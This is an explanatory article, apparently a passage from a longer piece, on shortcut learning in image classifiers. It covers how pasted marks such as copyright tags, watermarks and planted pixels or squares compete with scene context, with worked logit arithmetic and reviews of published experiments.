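# Spurious correlations in image classifiers: whether pasted local features override scene context

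## How a classifier weighs one part of a picture against the rest

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "carton" or "book jacket". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's many numerical weights until its labels match those that people gave to a collection of example pictures. This strengthens the network's response to any pattern that helps predict the label, even if the pattern has little to do with the thing the label names. If many of the horse photographs in a collection carry the same copyright tag, the tag helps predict "horse", and the network may come to rely on it.

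Such a tag is a local cue, a small region of an image (a mark, a patch, a word or a cut-out object) that a classifier may treat as evidence for a class. The scene context is everything in the image outside the cue, including the background and any other objects. When the cue and the scene point to the same class, the predicted label does not show which of them produced it. Pasting the horse tag onto a photograph of a car makes them point to different classes. Whether the classifier then outputs "horse" or "car" depends on how the network combines evidence from different parts of the picture, much of which is done by simple arithmetic.

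### Logits and probabilities

A classifier with a thousand classes ends in a thousand scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With z(A) for the logit of class A:

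P(A) = exp(z(A)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C)) + …]

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits, called the margin, is more informative. If A and B are the only possible classes, the margin m = z(A) − z(B) determines the probability of A: P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of 5 gives 99.3%.

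This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so a large change in logits may barely change the probability. Suppose that pasting a cue moves the margin by 3 in favour of A. If the margin was −1.5 before, P(A) rises from 18% to 82%. If it was −8, P(A) rises only from 0.03% to 0.67%, and someone who looks only at probabilities could conclude that the cue did nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, in experiments on language models, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The slope of the curve is P(1 − P) (*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, 2026), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and less than 0.01 at 99%.

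This problem occurs with real pictures. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) ranked crops of an image by log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), instead of probability, because several crops had probabilities very close to 100% and log-odds have no upper limit. With two classes, the log-odds equal the margin.

### Spurious correlations and shortcut learning

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, expresses the statistical part of this definition as an inequality: the probability of the label given the feature differs from the overall probability of the label. A mane satisfies this inequality for "horse" just as well as a copyright tag does, so identifying the spurious correlation also requires a human judgement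 about meaning, which no statistic computed from the training set can supply. The paper also distinguishes the correlations in the data from those that a trained model relies on, which may be only a few of them. Finding a tag on the horse photographs therefore shows only that the network could have learned to rely on it, and an experiment is needed to determine whether it did.

The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The usual benchmark splits one collection of pictures at random into training and test sets, so any accidental link in the training set turns up in the test set too.

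Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network did very well on test pictures with the same layout, where all three rules give the right answer. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location. Nothing in the training data marked that rule as wrong, and the researchers write that which solution is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

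Shortcuts still have no single formal definition. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three in use. These define a shortcut by its failure on data from a different source, by the lack of a causal link between feature and label, or by how easily a tiny, deliberately chosen disturbance breaks the feature. They propose a definition that compares two features on pairs of images, for a task with two classes. A horse with the tag and a horse without it should receive the same label, and a horse and a car that both carry the tag should receive different labels. A network that relies only on the tag gets both pairs wrong and has a shortcut bias of 1, the maximum, while a network that relies only on the animal or vehicle has a bias of 0. This definition is appealing because it makes a shortcut relative. The tag is a shortcut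 compared with the horse, for a given network, and the evidence comes from pictures where the two features point to different labels.

### The insertion test

Researchers rarely find such pictures, so they make them. In an insertion test, they paste a cue into images that lack it, keep everything else the same, and measure how the classifier's output changes.

Removal tests are older than computers. Clever Hans, a horse shown in Germany in the early twentieth century, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when the questioner was in view and 2 out of 35 otherwise; the horse was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. Some critics have since objected that Pfungst should also have acted out the posture at a wrong number to see whether Hans would stop there. This insertion test would have been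 stricter because it predicts a specific wrong answer, whereas removing something can ruin performance for many reasons.

For a cue that points to class A and a scene that shows class B, a full insertion test uses four images:

| Image | Content | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cue alone | The cue on a blank background | The cue's evidence for A with little or nothing against it |
| Scene alone | A picture of B without the cue | The margin that the cue has to overcome |
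| Agreement | The cue in a picture of A | What the cue adds where the scene already favours A |
| Conflict | The cue in a picture of B | Which of the two decides the label |

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, use a closely related set of views, although their cue is a texture laid over the whole photograph rather than a local one. The views are a matched image, a conflict image, one with the texture suppressed and one with the object suppressed. They could not cut the objects out for the last view because their photographs came without object outlines. Instead, they blurred the picture, lowered its resolution and contrast, and mixed 10% of it with 90% texture, which they call an approximation. Cue-alone images often involve this kind of compromise.

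The main results come from conflict images. The cue overrides the scene when the classifier assigns a conflict image to the cue's class. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes to the cue's class after the paste. Park and colleagues sensibly count how often the label follows the object separately from how often it follows the texture, since the two shares need not add up to 100%. The network may predict a third class, so a paste can make the prediction wrong without changing it to the cue's class.

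Confidence is a poor substitute for either count. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, point out that a label can flip while the probability of the top class stays the same, as when an image goes from 90% "car" to 90% "horse". They also prove that an edit can change the label only if the original margin between the top class and the runner-up is no larger than the absolute change in the top logit plus the largest absolute change in any other logit. For example, an image with a margin of 10 will keep its label if a paste moves each logit by 4. Kalita and Singh count a change to any class as a flip, whereas the flip rate here counts only changes to the cue's class.

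A flip rate should be reported with a logit change, the difference in logits before and after the paste, because a yes-or-no measure can give zero credit to a contributor that falls just short of the threshold and full credit to one that crosses it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for much the same reason. When comparing two classes, the most useful logit change is the change in the margin between them.

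The margin between a classifier's scores for two classes can change because one score rose or because the other fell. Pasting anything over the bonnet of a car removes evidence for "car" and creates sharp edges that ordinary photographs do not have. To separate these effects from the meaning of the cue, an experimenter needs a control paste, a matched edit that involves the same pasting but does not point to the wrong class. If the cue is a tag, a scrambled tag of the same size in the same place would do. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 cars "horse" with the real tag and 3 with the scrambled one. The tag's content then accounts for about 37 of the 40. Without the control, the experimenter could not tell whether the content accounted for 37 of them or only 5.

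### Adding up the cells

The simplest model of how a tag covering a twentieth of a picture can outweigh the car that fills most of it comes from the last two steps of a convolutional network, a common classifier design. The network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and ends with a coarse grid called the final feature map. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a long list of numbers, called features, that measure how strongly various visual patterns are present around that place.

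Two operations lead from the grid to the logits. Global average pooling takes the mean of each feature over all 49 cells. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight that belongs to the class and adds up the products. Both steps consist only of adding and multiplying by constants, so their order does not matter, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, exploited to draw maps of the regions behind a label. One can apply the class weights to each cell first and average afterwards:

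contribution of a cell to class A = sum over features of (weight of the feature for A × value of the feature in the cell)

z(A) = mean of the contributions of all cells to A

(There may also be a constant for each class, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it made almost no difference.) The same holds for the margin between A and B, which is the mean over the cells of each cell's preference for A over B. If a cue fills k of the 49 cells and favours A by s in each, while each of the other cells favours B by b, the margin is

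m = [k × s − (49 − k) × b] / 49

and the cue wins when k × s is greater than (49 − k) × b. In words, its area times its strength must exceed the opposing sum.

In an invented example, a cue fills 2 cells and favours A by 30 in each, for a total of 60. If the other 47 cells oppose A by an average of b, their total is 47 × b. As the scene becomes less neutral, b grows and the balance shifts away from A.

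| Preference of each scene cell for B (b) | Margin before the paste | Margin after the paste | Change in margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.22 | 1.22 | A |
| 1 | −1 | +0.27 | 1.27 | A |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.21 | 1.29 | B |

The cue and the scene break even at b = 60/47, or about 1.28. Each cue cell is then more than twenty times as strong as each scene cell, but the scene has 47 cells and the cue has only 2. A cue's win on an empty background, where b is 0, is therefore weak evidence that it would win in a full scene.

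The fourth column shows that the cue contributes nearly the same amount in every row, between 1.22 and 1.29 logits. The small rise comes from the 2 scene cells that the cue covers, which no longer count for B. Yet the cue decides the label in two rows and not in the third. An experimenter who recorded only whether the label flipped would conclude that the cue failed in the full scene, while one who recorded only the logit change would conclude that the scene made no difference.

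The mean does not depend on how the opposing evidence is spread across cells. A car that fills 20 cells and favours B by 3 in each, on a background that favours neither class, also adds up to 60 and cancels the cue. A larger cue can still outweigh the scene. At b = 1.5, a cue with the same strength per cell that fills 3 cells instead of 2 brings the margin back to +0.43.

All this assumes that the network averages each feature over the map. Some networks instead use max pooling, which keeps only each feature's highest value. Zhou and colleagues remark that low scores in the rest of the image then have no effect on the result. In such a network, the area a cue covers would matter little, and a small, strong cue could far more easily outweigh the rest of the picture.

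For an ordinary network, the sum is exact over cells but only approximate over regions of the picture, because each cell depends on pixels well beyond its own square. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks in which the sum is exact over small regions too. Their BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50 that replace most of the filters combining neighbouring positions with filters that cover a single position. Each cell therefore depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, depending on the version. Each patch yields its own evidence for every class, and the logit is the average over the patches. Because the network has no access to how the parts fit together, a picture of five unconnected wheels would count as better evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

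On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the version of the network that adds up evidence from 33-pixel patches had the right class among its five highest scores 87.6% of the time. The version with 17-pixel patches did so 80.5% of the time, about the level of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Adding up local evidence therefore works well on ordinary photographs, and the patches show what that evidence is. Fingers against a greenish background count towards "tench", because anglers hold this fish up for the camera. Prominent lettering on a picture of a miniskirt led the network to classify it as "book jacket".

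In another check, Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence with a 1 if it passed a threshold and a 0 if it did not. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. On normal photographs, the number of patches supporting a class therefore seems to matter more than how strongly each one supports it. A cue with a value of 30 in one cell is a different kind of input, and it can outweigh the other cells only because the ordinary average does not cap the value of a single cell.

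### Where the additive model fails

In most networks, the cue's contribution per cell depends somewhat on its surroundings, although the worked example fixes it at 30. A cell's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. For ResNet-50, this region is 483 pixels wide, according to the software library *receptive field*, which accompanies the article *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel picture, so in principle the scene can change the features in the cue's own cells, and the cue can change the features in cells that show only scene.

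In practice, nearby pixels count for much more than distant ones. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by how much a cell's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. They found that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has any real effect. That fraction tends to grow during training. The pixels immediately around a cue are therefore the most likely to cause the model trouble, and those in the far corners of the picture are the least likely.

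Brendel and Bethge tested whether the effects of masking separate patches in a grid one at a time add up to the effect of masking them all together. In a BagNet they must, provided the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, they nearly did once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches. The additive model is probably best treated as a first estimate that is less reliable for these networks.

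Vision transformers depart further from weighting each part of a picture by its area. These networks cut the picture into square patches, turn each into a list of numbers called a token, and update every token with a weighted mixture of the others. This mechanism, called self-attention, can mix tokens at any distance and computes the weights afresh for every picture. A token in one corner can therefore alter the features of a token in the opposite corner from an early layer on. The cue may get far more or far less weight than its area would suggest, and its area does not predict which.

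The remaining weak spot is the row with b = 0, which treats an empty background as neutral, but a black one may not be. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that blacking out patches pushed ResNet-50's predictions towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report a similar drift in a vision transformer, from "tumour" to "healthy" on brain scans with the tumour still in view. In the model used here, a black cell can therefore shift the margin. If each of the 47 black cells favoured A by 0.5, the cue-alone margin would be +1.70 instead of +1.22; if each favoured B by 0.5, it would be +0.74. For a fair cue-alone test, the experimenter also needs to measure the logits of the blank background without the cue and subtract them.

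## A copyright tag on horse photographs and a watermark on carton photographs

About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Researchers used this collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 everyday classes for years to compare classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) showed that one classifier trained on the collection relied on the tag.

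Only a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, but it rarely appears in other pictures, so it is a very good sign of a horse. The tag is about as common in the test pictures, so the test results did not reveal the problem.

The classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type than a neural network. It describes many small patches of a picture by the directions of their edges, compares them with 256 typical patches, and condenses the result into a long list of numbers. It makes one list for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, then joins them. Each of the twenty classes has its own detector, which computes a weighted sum of the joined list. Because the bottom left quarter has its own entries in the list, a detector can give weight to a pattern that always appears there.

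For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues took a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on PASCAL VOC. It recognized horses about as well as the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

### How heatmaps exposed the tag

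The difference showed up in heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its share in the classifier's score. The researchers computed them with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score for "horse" and passes it back through the classifier one step at a time. At each step, a unit j divides its relevance R(j) among its inputs in proportion to z(i,j), the amount that input i contributed to the unit's value:

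R(i) = sum over j of [z(i,j) / sum over all inputs of z(·,j)] × R(j)

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the corner with the tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already extended the method to Fisher vector classifiers and used it to look for flaws in the same collection.

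Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort thousands of heatmaps, too many to study one by one. It shrinks every heatmap of a class to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers and links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. The graph Laplacian of these links is L = D − W, where the matrix W records the links and the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's total number of links. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group of heatmaps. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

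For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The analysis found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The tag probably forms two groups because its position in the grid depends on the picture's shape. When the researchers sorted the photographs or the network's heatmaps instead, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. Comparing the photographs would therefore have given a person little reason to suspect four strategies.

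With SpRAy, someone still has to recognise what a group has in common, but they don't have to guess it in advance. SpRAy revealed that the deep network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which the researchers had missed when they went through the heatmaps by hand.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it in

A heatmap depends on the rule for dividing the score, so the researchers also edited pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. The appendix shows two horse photographs that lost the label this way.

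For the insertion test, the researchers placed a sports car on a green meadow. The horse detector correctly found no horse in this picture, but it detected one once the tag was added. The main text describes this as a change from "car" to "horse", but gives no scores from before or after either edit. Because the classifier has twenty separate detectors, it can detect a horse and still detect a car, so the appendix example by itself shows only that the tag can trigger the horse detector. The meadow also makes a false horse detection easier to trigger, since this classifier relies heavily on backgrounds and a horse is more likely to be in a meadow than in a car park. The example also has no control in which something other than the tag was pasted into the picture.

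Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, ran such tests on many more pictures. They applied SpRAy to VGG-16, the older convolutional network, and found suspicious marks in several ImageNet classes. They then added most of the marks to 2,000 random pictures from other classes and removed them from pictures of the original class.

| Mark and its class | Mean change in the class's probability when added | Mean change when removed |
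|---|---|---|
| Rounded picture corners, "stole" (a shawl) | +0.0004 (2,000 pictures) | −0.18 (10 pictures) |
| Wooden mannequin head, "stole" | +0.008 (10) | −0.37 (13) |
| First puzzle pattern, "jigsaw puzzle" | +0.016 (2,000) | −0.01 (44) |
| Third puzzle pattern, "jigsaw puzzle" | +0.954 (2,000) | −0.93 (44) |
| Grey border, "mountain bike" | +0.0001 (2,000) | +0.02 (17) |

Removing the mannequin head greatly reduced the probability of "stole", but adding the head to other pictures barely raised it. A mark can strongly affect the prediction when the scene matches it and still fail to override a different scene, so a removal test is a poor guide to whether the mark will override scene context. The rounded corners moved "stole" up by an average of 58 places in the ranking of the thousand classes with almost no change in its probability, because the softmax curve is flat at low probabilities.

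The third puzzle pattern is the only one in this table that clearly overrides the scene. It raised the average probability of "jigsaw puzzle" by 0.954, so more than 90% of the pictures must have ended up with a probability above one half for that label, and therefore with the label itself. But puzzle lines laid over a photograph are arguably part of what makes it a picture of a jigsaw puzzle, so this is a doubtful example of a spurious correlation.

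### The watermark on cartons

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, usually naming a box factory or a contact there. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), an earlier SpRAy analysis had already found that VGG-16 used this watermark as a shortcut, though *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) presents the shortcut as a new discovery. A heatmap is less helpful here than with the horse tag, because the watermark lies on top of the box.

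None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. Li and colleagues ran a large insertion test, laying six half-transparent white characters (the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times) across the middle of every validation picture. The resulting set, ImageNet-W, has 50 pictures for each of the thousand classes, so it contains 50 agreement images (cartons with the watermark) and 49,950 conflict images. The text is 36 pixels high on a picture 224 pixels wide and runs almost from edge to edge, so it touches about 14 of the 49 cells in ResNet-50's final feature map. The watermark is a much larger cue than the horse tag, although its strokes are thin.

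Accuracy fell in all 19 models that Li and colleagues tested, by an average of 10.7 percentage points. The table gives a selection. Models marked "Labels only" learned only from ImageNet's labelled training pictures; the others first learned from other material or by another method.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in mean probability of "carton" (points) | Additional cartons recognised, out of 50 |
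|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels only | 76.1% | −26.7 | +7.56 | 20 |
| RegNet, a larger convolutional network, labels only | 80.8% | −14.1 | +3.74 | 16 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32), labels only | 75.9% | −8.7 | +1.20 | 17 |
| Larger vision transformer (ViT-L/16), labels only | 79.6% | −6.2 | +0.82 | 17 |
| MAE, which first learned to fill in hidden patches | 86.9% | −3.5 | +0.43 | 15 |
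| SWAG, which first learned from 3.6 billion web pictures | 88.5% | −3.1 | +0.35 | 9 |
| CLIP, which learned to match 2 billion pictures with captions | 77.9% | −3.6 | +0.03 | 8 |

ResNet-50 and the smaller vision transformer are almost equally accurate on clean pictures. The watermark helps them nearly equally on cartons, so both seem to have learned to associate it with cartons. Yet the watermark reduces the transformer's overall accuracy by a third as much as ResNet-50's. The difference may depend more on how much the rest of the picture still influences each model's prediction when the watermark is present than on whether the model learned the association.

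CLIP's carton pictures came from the web, where many carton pictures also have watermarks. Li and colleagues confirmed this in LAION, a public collection used to train models like CLIP. CLIP can also read words in pictures, which is a different way that a mark can influence the label.

Some of the lost accuracy must come simply from covering the middle of the picture with text. ImageNet-W has no scrambled watermark to measure this effect, but two other results allow a rough estimate. Li and colleagues tested other texts on ResNet-50. The English word "shortcut" lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and the first twelve letters of the alphabet by 5.5, compared with 26.6 for the original characters. They also retrained only the model's last layer on pictures with random watermarks, which reduced the loss from 25.4 points to 5.8. Both comparisons suggest that covering the picture accounts for about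 6 points and the learned response to this kind of text for about 20.

The results for the other texts also cast doubt on the researchers' view that a watermark's presence matters, not its content. The Chinese numerals from one to six, which have few strokes, caused a drop of only 6.1 points, hardly more than Latin letters did. Li and colleagues suspect that the simpler shapes explain this, which seems right, but it would mean that the shape of the text matters a good deal.

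### A higher score, a new label and a win against most scenes

These tests best support the weakest of three possible claims, that a mark raises the score of its class. The mean probability of "carton" rose in all 19 models, each tested on 50,000 pictures. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added seven random Chinese characters at a random place in 998 pictures and measured the scores of 20 networks. They calculated how often a picture with the characters gets a higher score for a class than a picture without them. Besides "carton", the classes that responded strongly included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive to the characters. The response of these other classes may help explain ResNet-50's loss of accuracy, since its probability for "carton" rose by far less than its accuracy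 fell. However, these results are for scores and don't show whether the labels changed.

The evidence for the second claim, that the mark is enough to change the label, is a single car picture for the horse tag but much more for the watermark. The watermark led ResNet-50 to label at least 20 of the 50 carton pictures "carton", although the scene also supported that label. For pictures where the scene and the watermark conflict, Li and colleagues show individual cases, such as a goldfish relabeled "carton". The watermark also made ResNet-50 lose the correct label on at least 13,000 of the 50,000 pictures, but it is unknown how many of these were relabeled "carton", because the researchers report the mean probability of that label and not the flip rate.

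One car image cannot support the third claim, that the mark overrides most scenes. The evidence for the watermark suggests the opposite. ResNet-50, the model with the largest loss, still labelled 49.4% of the watermarked pictures correctly. Its mean probability for "carton" was only about 7.6%, so at most about 15% of the pictures can have been given a "carton" probability above one half. The true flip rate is probably close to these figures. In CLIP, the mean probability rose by 0.03 points, so the watermark can only rarely have overridden the scene.

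In a small experiment, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on five classes of pictures. Some of the garbage truck pictures had a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner. Adding this watermark to all 250 test pictures lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 96.4%, a net loss of four or five correct classifications.

### Later work

The 2023 paper found that training a network to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple linear model. Suppose the model chooses the right label when a score is positive, and the object adds 3 to that score, the background adds 2 and a mark subtracts 4. The score is 1, so the model chooses correctly. If training then removes the background's influence, the score falls to −1 and the model chooses the wrong label, even though the mark's influence has not grown. Scene context can therefore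 offset the effect of a mark even when the context is itself a shortcut.

The evidence of this effect is slight for the carton watermark. After Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on pictures with swapped backgrounds, the watermark helped it recognise 18 more cartons, up from 15, while the overall loss of accuracy stayed at about 25 points. Their stronger evidence comes from UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which each car appears with a second object.

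There appears to be no published test of the original carton watermark on models released in 2025 or 2026. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the name ImageNet-W for a different dataset, which covers ten classes and has text linked to each class added to the training pictures. The three models the paper tests, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, all date from 2023 or earlier.

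## Marks planted in training images, from one pixel to a coloured square

Researchers who add a mark to training pictures can choose which pictures carry it, and they can train the same network again without the mark. Nobody controlled how many of ImageNet's carton pictures would have a watermark.

Planted marks also make it easier to separate two errors. Conflict images, which show the mark on a picture of another class, test for false alarms, where the network outputs the mark's class. A miss occurs when the network fails to recognise the mark's own class in a picture without the mark, so clean pictures test for it.

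### A single pixel

Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, planted the smallest possible mark. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "ship". They enlarged each picture from 32 to 224 pixels on a side and recoloured one of its 50,176 pixels. Every training picture carried such a pixel, and the pixel's colour and position depended on the class. The networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, were VGG-16 and ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50.

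Both networks were almost perfect on test images that had the pixel for their class. Accuracy fell to zero when the pixel came from another class, and to chance (10% for ten classes) when there was no pixel.

The researchers conclude that a single pixel "can override all the shape information" in the training pictures. The pixel does determine the label the network chooses. But a network that scores at chance on clean pictures gets no usable evidence from the scene, so the pixel had no competing evidence to override, much as if it were on a blank background. The result mainly shows that a network can fail to learn about objects when a mark already identifies the class.

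Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, found that earlier training on clean images doesn't prevent a network from coming to rely on a planted pixel. They trained VGG-16 on clean images until it was nearly 90% accurate, then continued training with the pixel added. Afterwards it scored 0% on conflict images and close to chance on clean ones, so it had lost what it had learned about the objects.

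In another experiment, only three of the ten classes were marked with a pixel. VGG-16 recognised nearly 90% of pictures from the other seven classes, so it could learn to recognise objects. On the three marked classes, it scored nearly 100% with the pixel and below chance without it, probably because every training picture without a pixel belonged to one of the seven unmarked classes, so a missing pixel was evidence against the marked ones.

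Malhotra and colleagues also left the pixel off some training pictures of every class. When 10% of the pictures lacked it, VGG-16's accuracy on clean test pictures rose from near chance to about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on unmarked pictures. When 30% lacked it, accuracy was higher but still below 90%. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and usually helps it generalise, lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

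A single pixel is an unusually sharp feature, especially in a photograph smoothed by enlargement. Smoothing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers got much the same results without enlarging the pictures. They replaced VGG-16's first layer with fixed filters, modelled on cells in the visual cortex, that respond to edges and bars of a chosen width. With filters that ignored the finest detail, accuracy was about the same whether the pixel indicated the right class, indicated the wrong one or was missing. But accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from about 95% to about 70%, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger mark could still pass through the filters.

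People seem to behave differently. In the experiments in *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), people learning new categories focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the category better.

### A three-pixel line in 30% of the pictures

A classifier is more likely to use the scene when most training pictures are unmarked. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) uses 45 tasks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In each task, 30% of the training pictures of one class had a red line in the upper left corner, and 30% of the other class had a blue one. The line was three pixels long in a picture of 1,024 pixels. It stood in for cues such as the markers in the corners of X-rays.

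For comparison, the researchers repeated the tasks with a faint mask of random noise spread over the whole picture. Each class had one fixed mask, and the masks again appeared in 30% of the training pictures.

The researchers trained two networks of different designs, ResNet-56 and VGG-11. Accuracy was very high when the mark matched the class and low when they swapped the two classes' marks, yet both networks still recognised clean pictures well. This is much better evidence that the mark overrides the scene than the single-pixel result, because the networks could label the pictures correctly from the scene alone until the wrong mark was added. The images with matching marks also serve as a control. They have a line of the same size in the same place, so the drop in accuracy must come from the line's colour and not from the editing.

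The noise mask produced the same pattern as the line, so a cue can mislead a network without being concentrated in one spot, if it reliably accompanies a class.

Dagaev and colleagues reduced the false alarms with the help of a second, very small network, which had a single convolutional layer with four filters. They reasoned that such a network could learn the line but little about dogs or ships. They trained it first and used its mistakes to weight the training pictures for the large network:

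weight of a picture = 1 − the small network's probability for the correct class

If the small network gives a marked image a probability of 0.95 and an unmarked one 0.55, their weights are 0.05 and 0.45, so the unmarked image counts nine times as much. After this training, the large network was about equally accurate on agreement, clean and conflict images.

The method depends on the first network being small. Using the weights alone, the researchers could tell pictures with the line from those without it with 91.5% accuracy when the weights came from the small network, and 70.0% when they came from a full-sized one. Since 70% of the pictures had no line, labelling every picture "unmarked" would also score 70%, so the weights from the full-sized network were practically useless. That network had probably learned to classify both marked and unmarked pictures.

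### A red square on sheep pictures

A miss is harder to diagnose than a false alarm because its cause isn't in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network often classified sheep as cows in the test pictures, which had no squares. The researchers don't report how often, and they didn't test cows with the square, so the experiment shows misses but not false alarms.

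They then applied Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, to a misclassified picture of a sheep, and it mostly highlighted the sheep. Heatmaps had revealed the copyright tag on horse photographs because the tag was in the pictures. Here the network had learned to associate sheep with a square, but the test picture had no square for the heatmap to highlight.

Bacha and George's alternative, training feature attribution, draws the heatmap on training pictures instead. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for a picture. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights describes how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The method has three steps:

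1. Compute this gradient for the test picture and for each training picture.
2. Score each training picture by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A positive score means that a small training step on that picture would reduce the loss on the test picture. A negative score means that it would increase it.
3. Take the training pictures with the most extreme scores and compute how much the score would change if each of their pixels changed slightly. These values form the heatmap.

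For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

The researchers also checked whether such heatmaps find pixels that matter. For each of 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, they kept only the top 20% of the training picture's pixels, trained the network on it for one step, and measured the loss on the test picture. The loss fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels and was no longer clear at 70%.

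### Why false alarms appear before misses

In a second experiment, Bacha and George measured both errors using the dog, ship and automobile pictures from CIFAR-10. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures and trained a small convolutional network from scratch. They repeated this with 17 different proportions of marked dogs, from 0% to 100%, and tested each network on dogs without the square and ships with it. The network trained with no marked dogs serves as a control for the effect of covering part of a ship.

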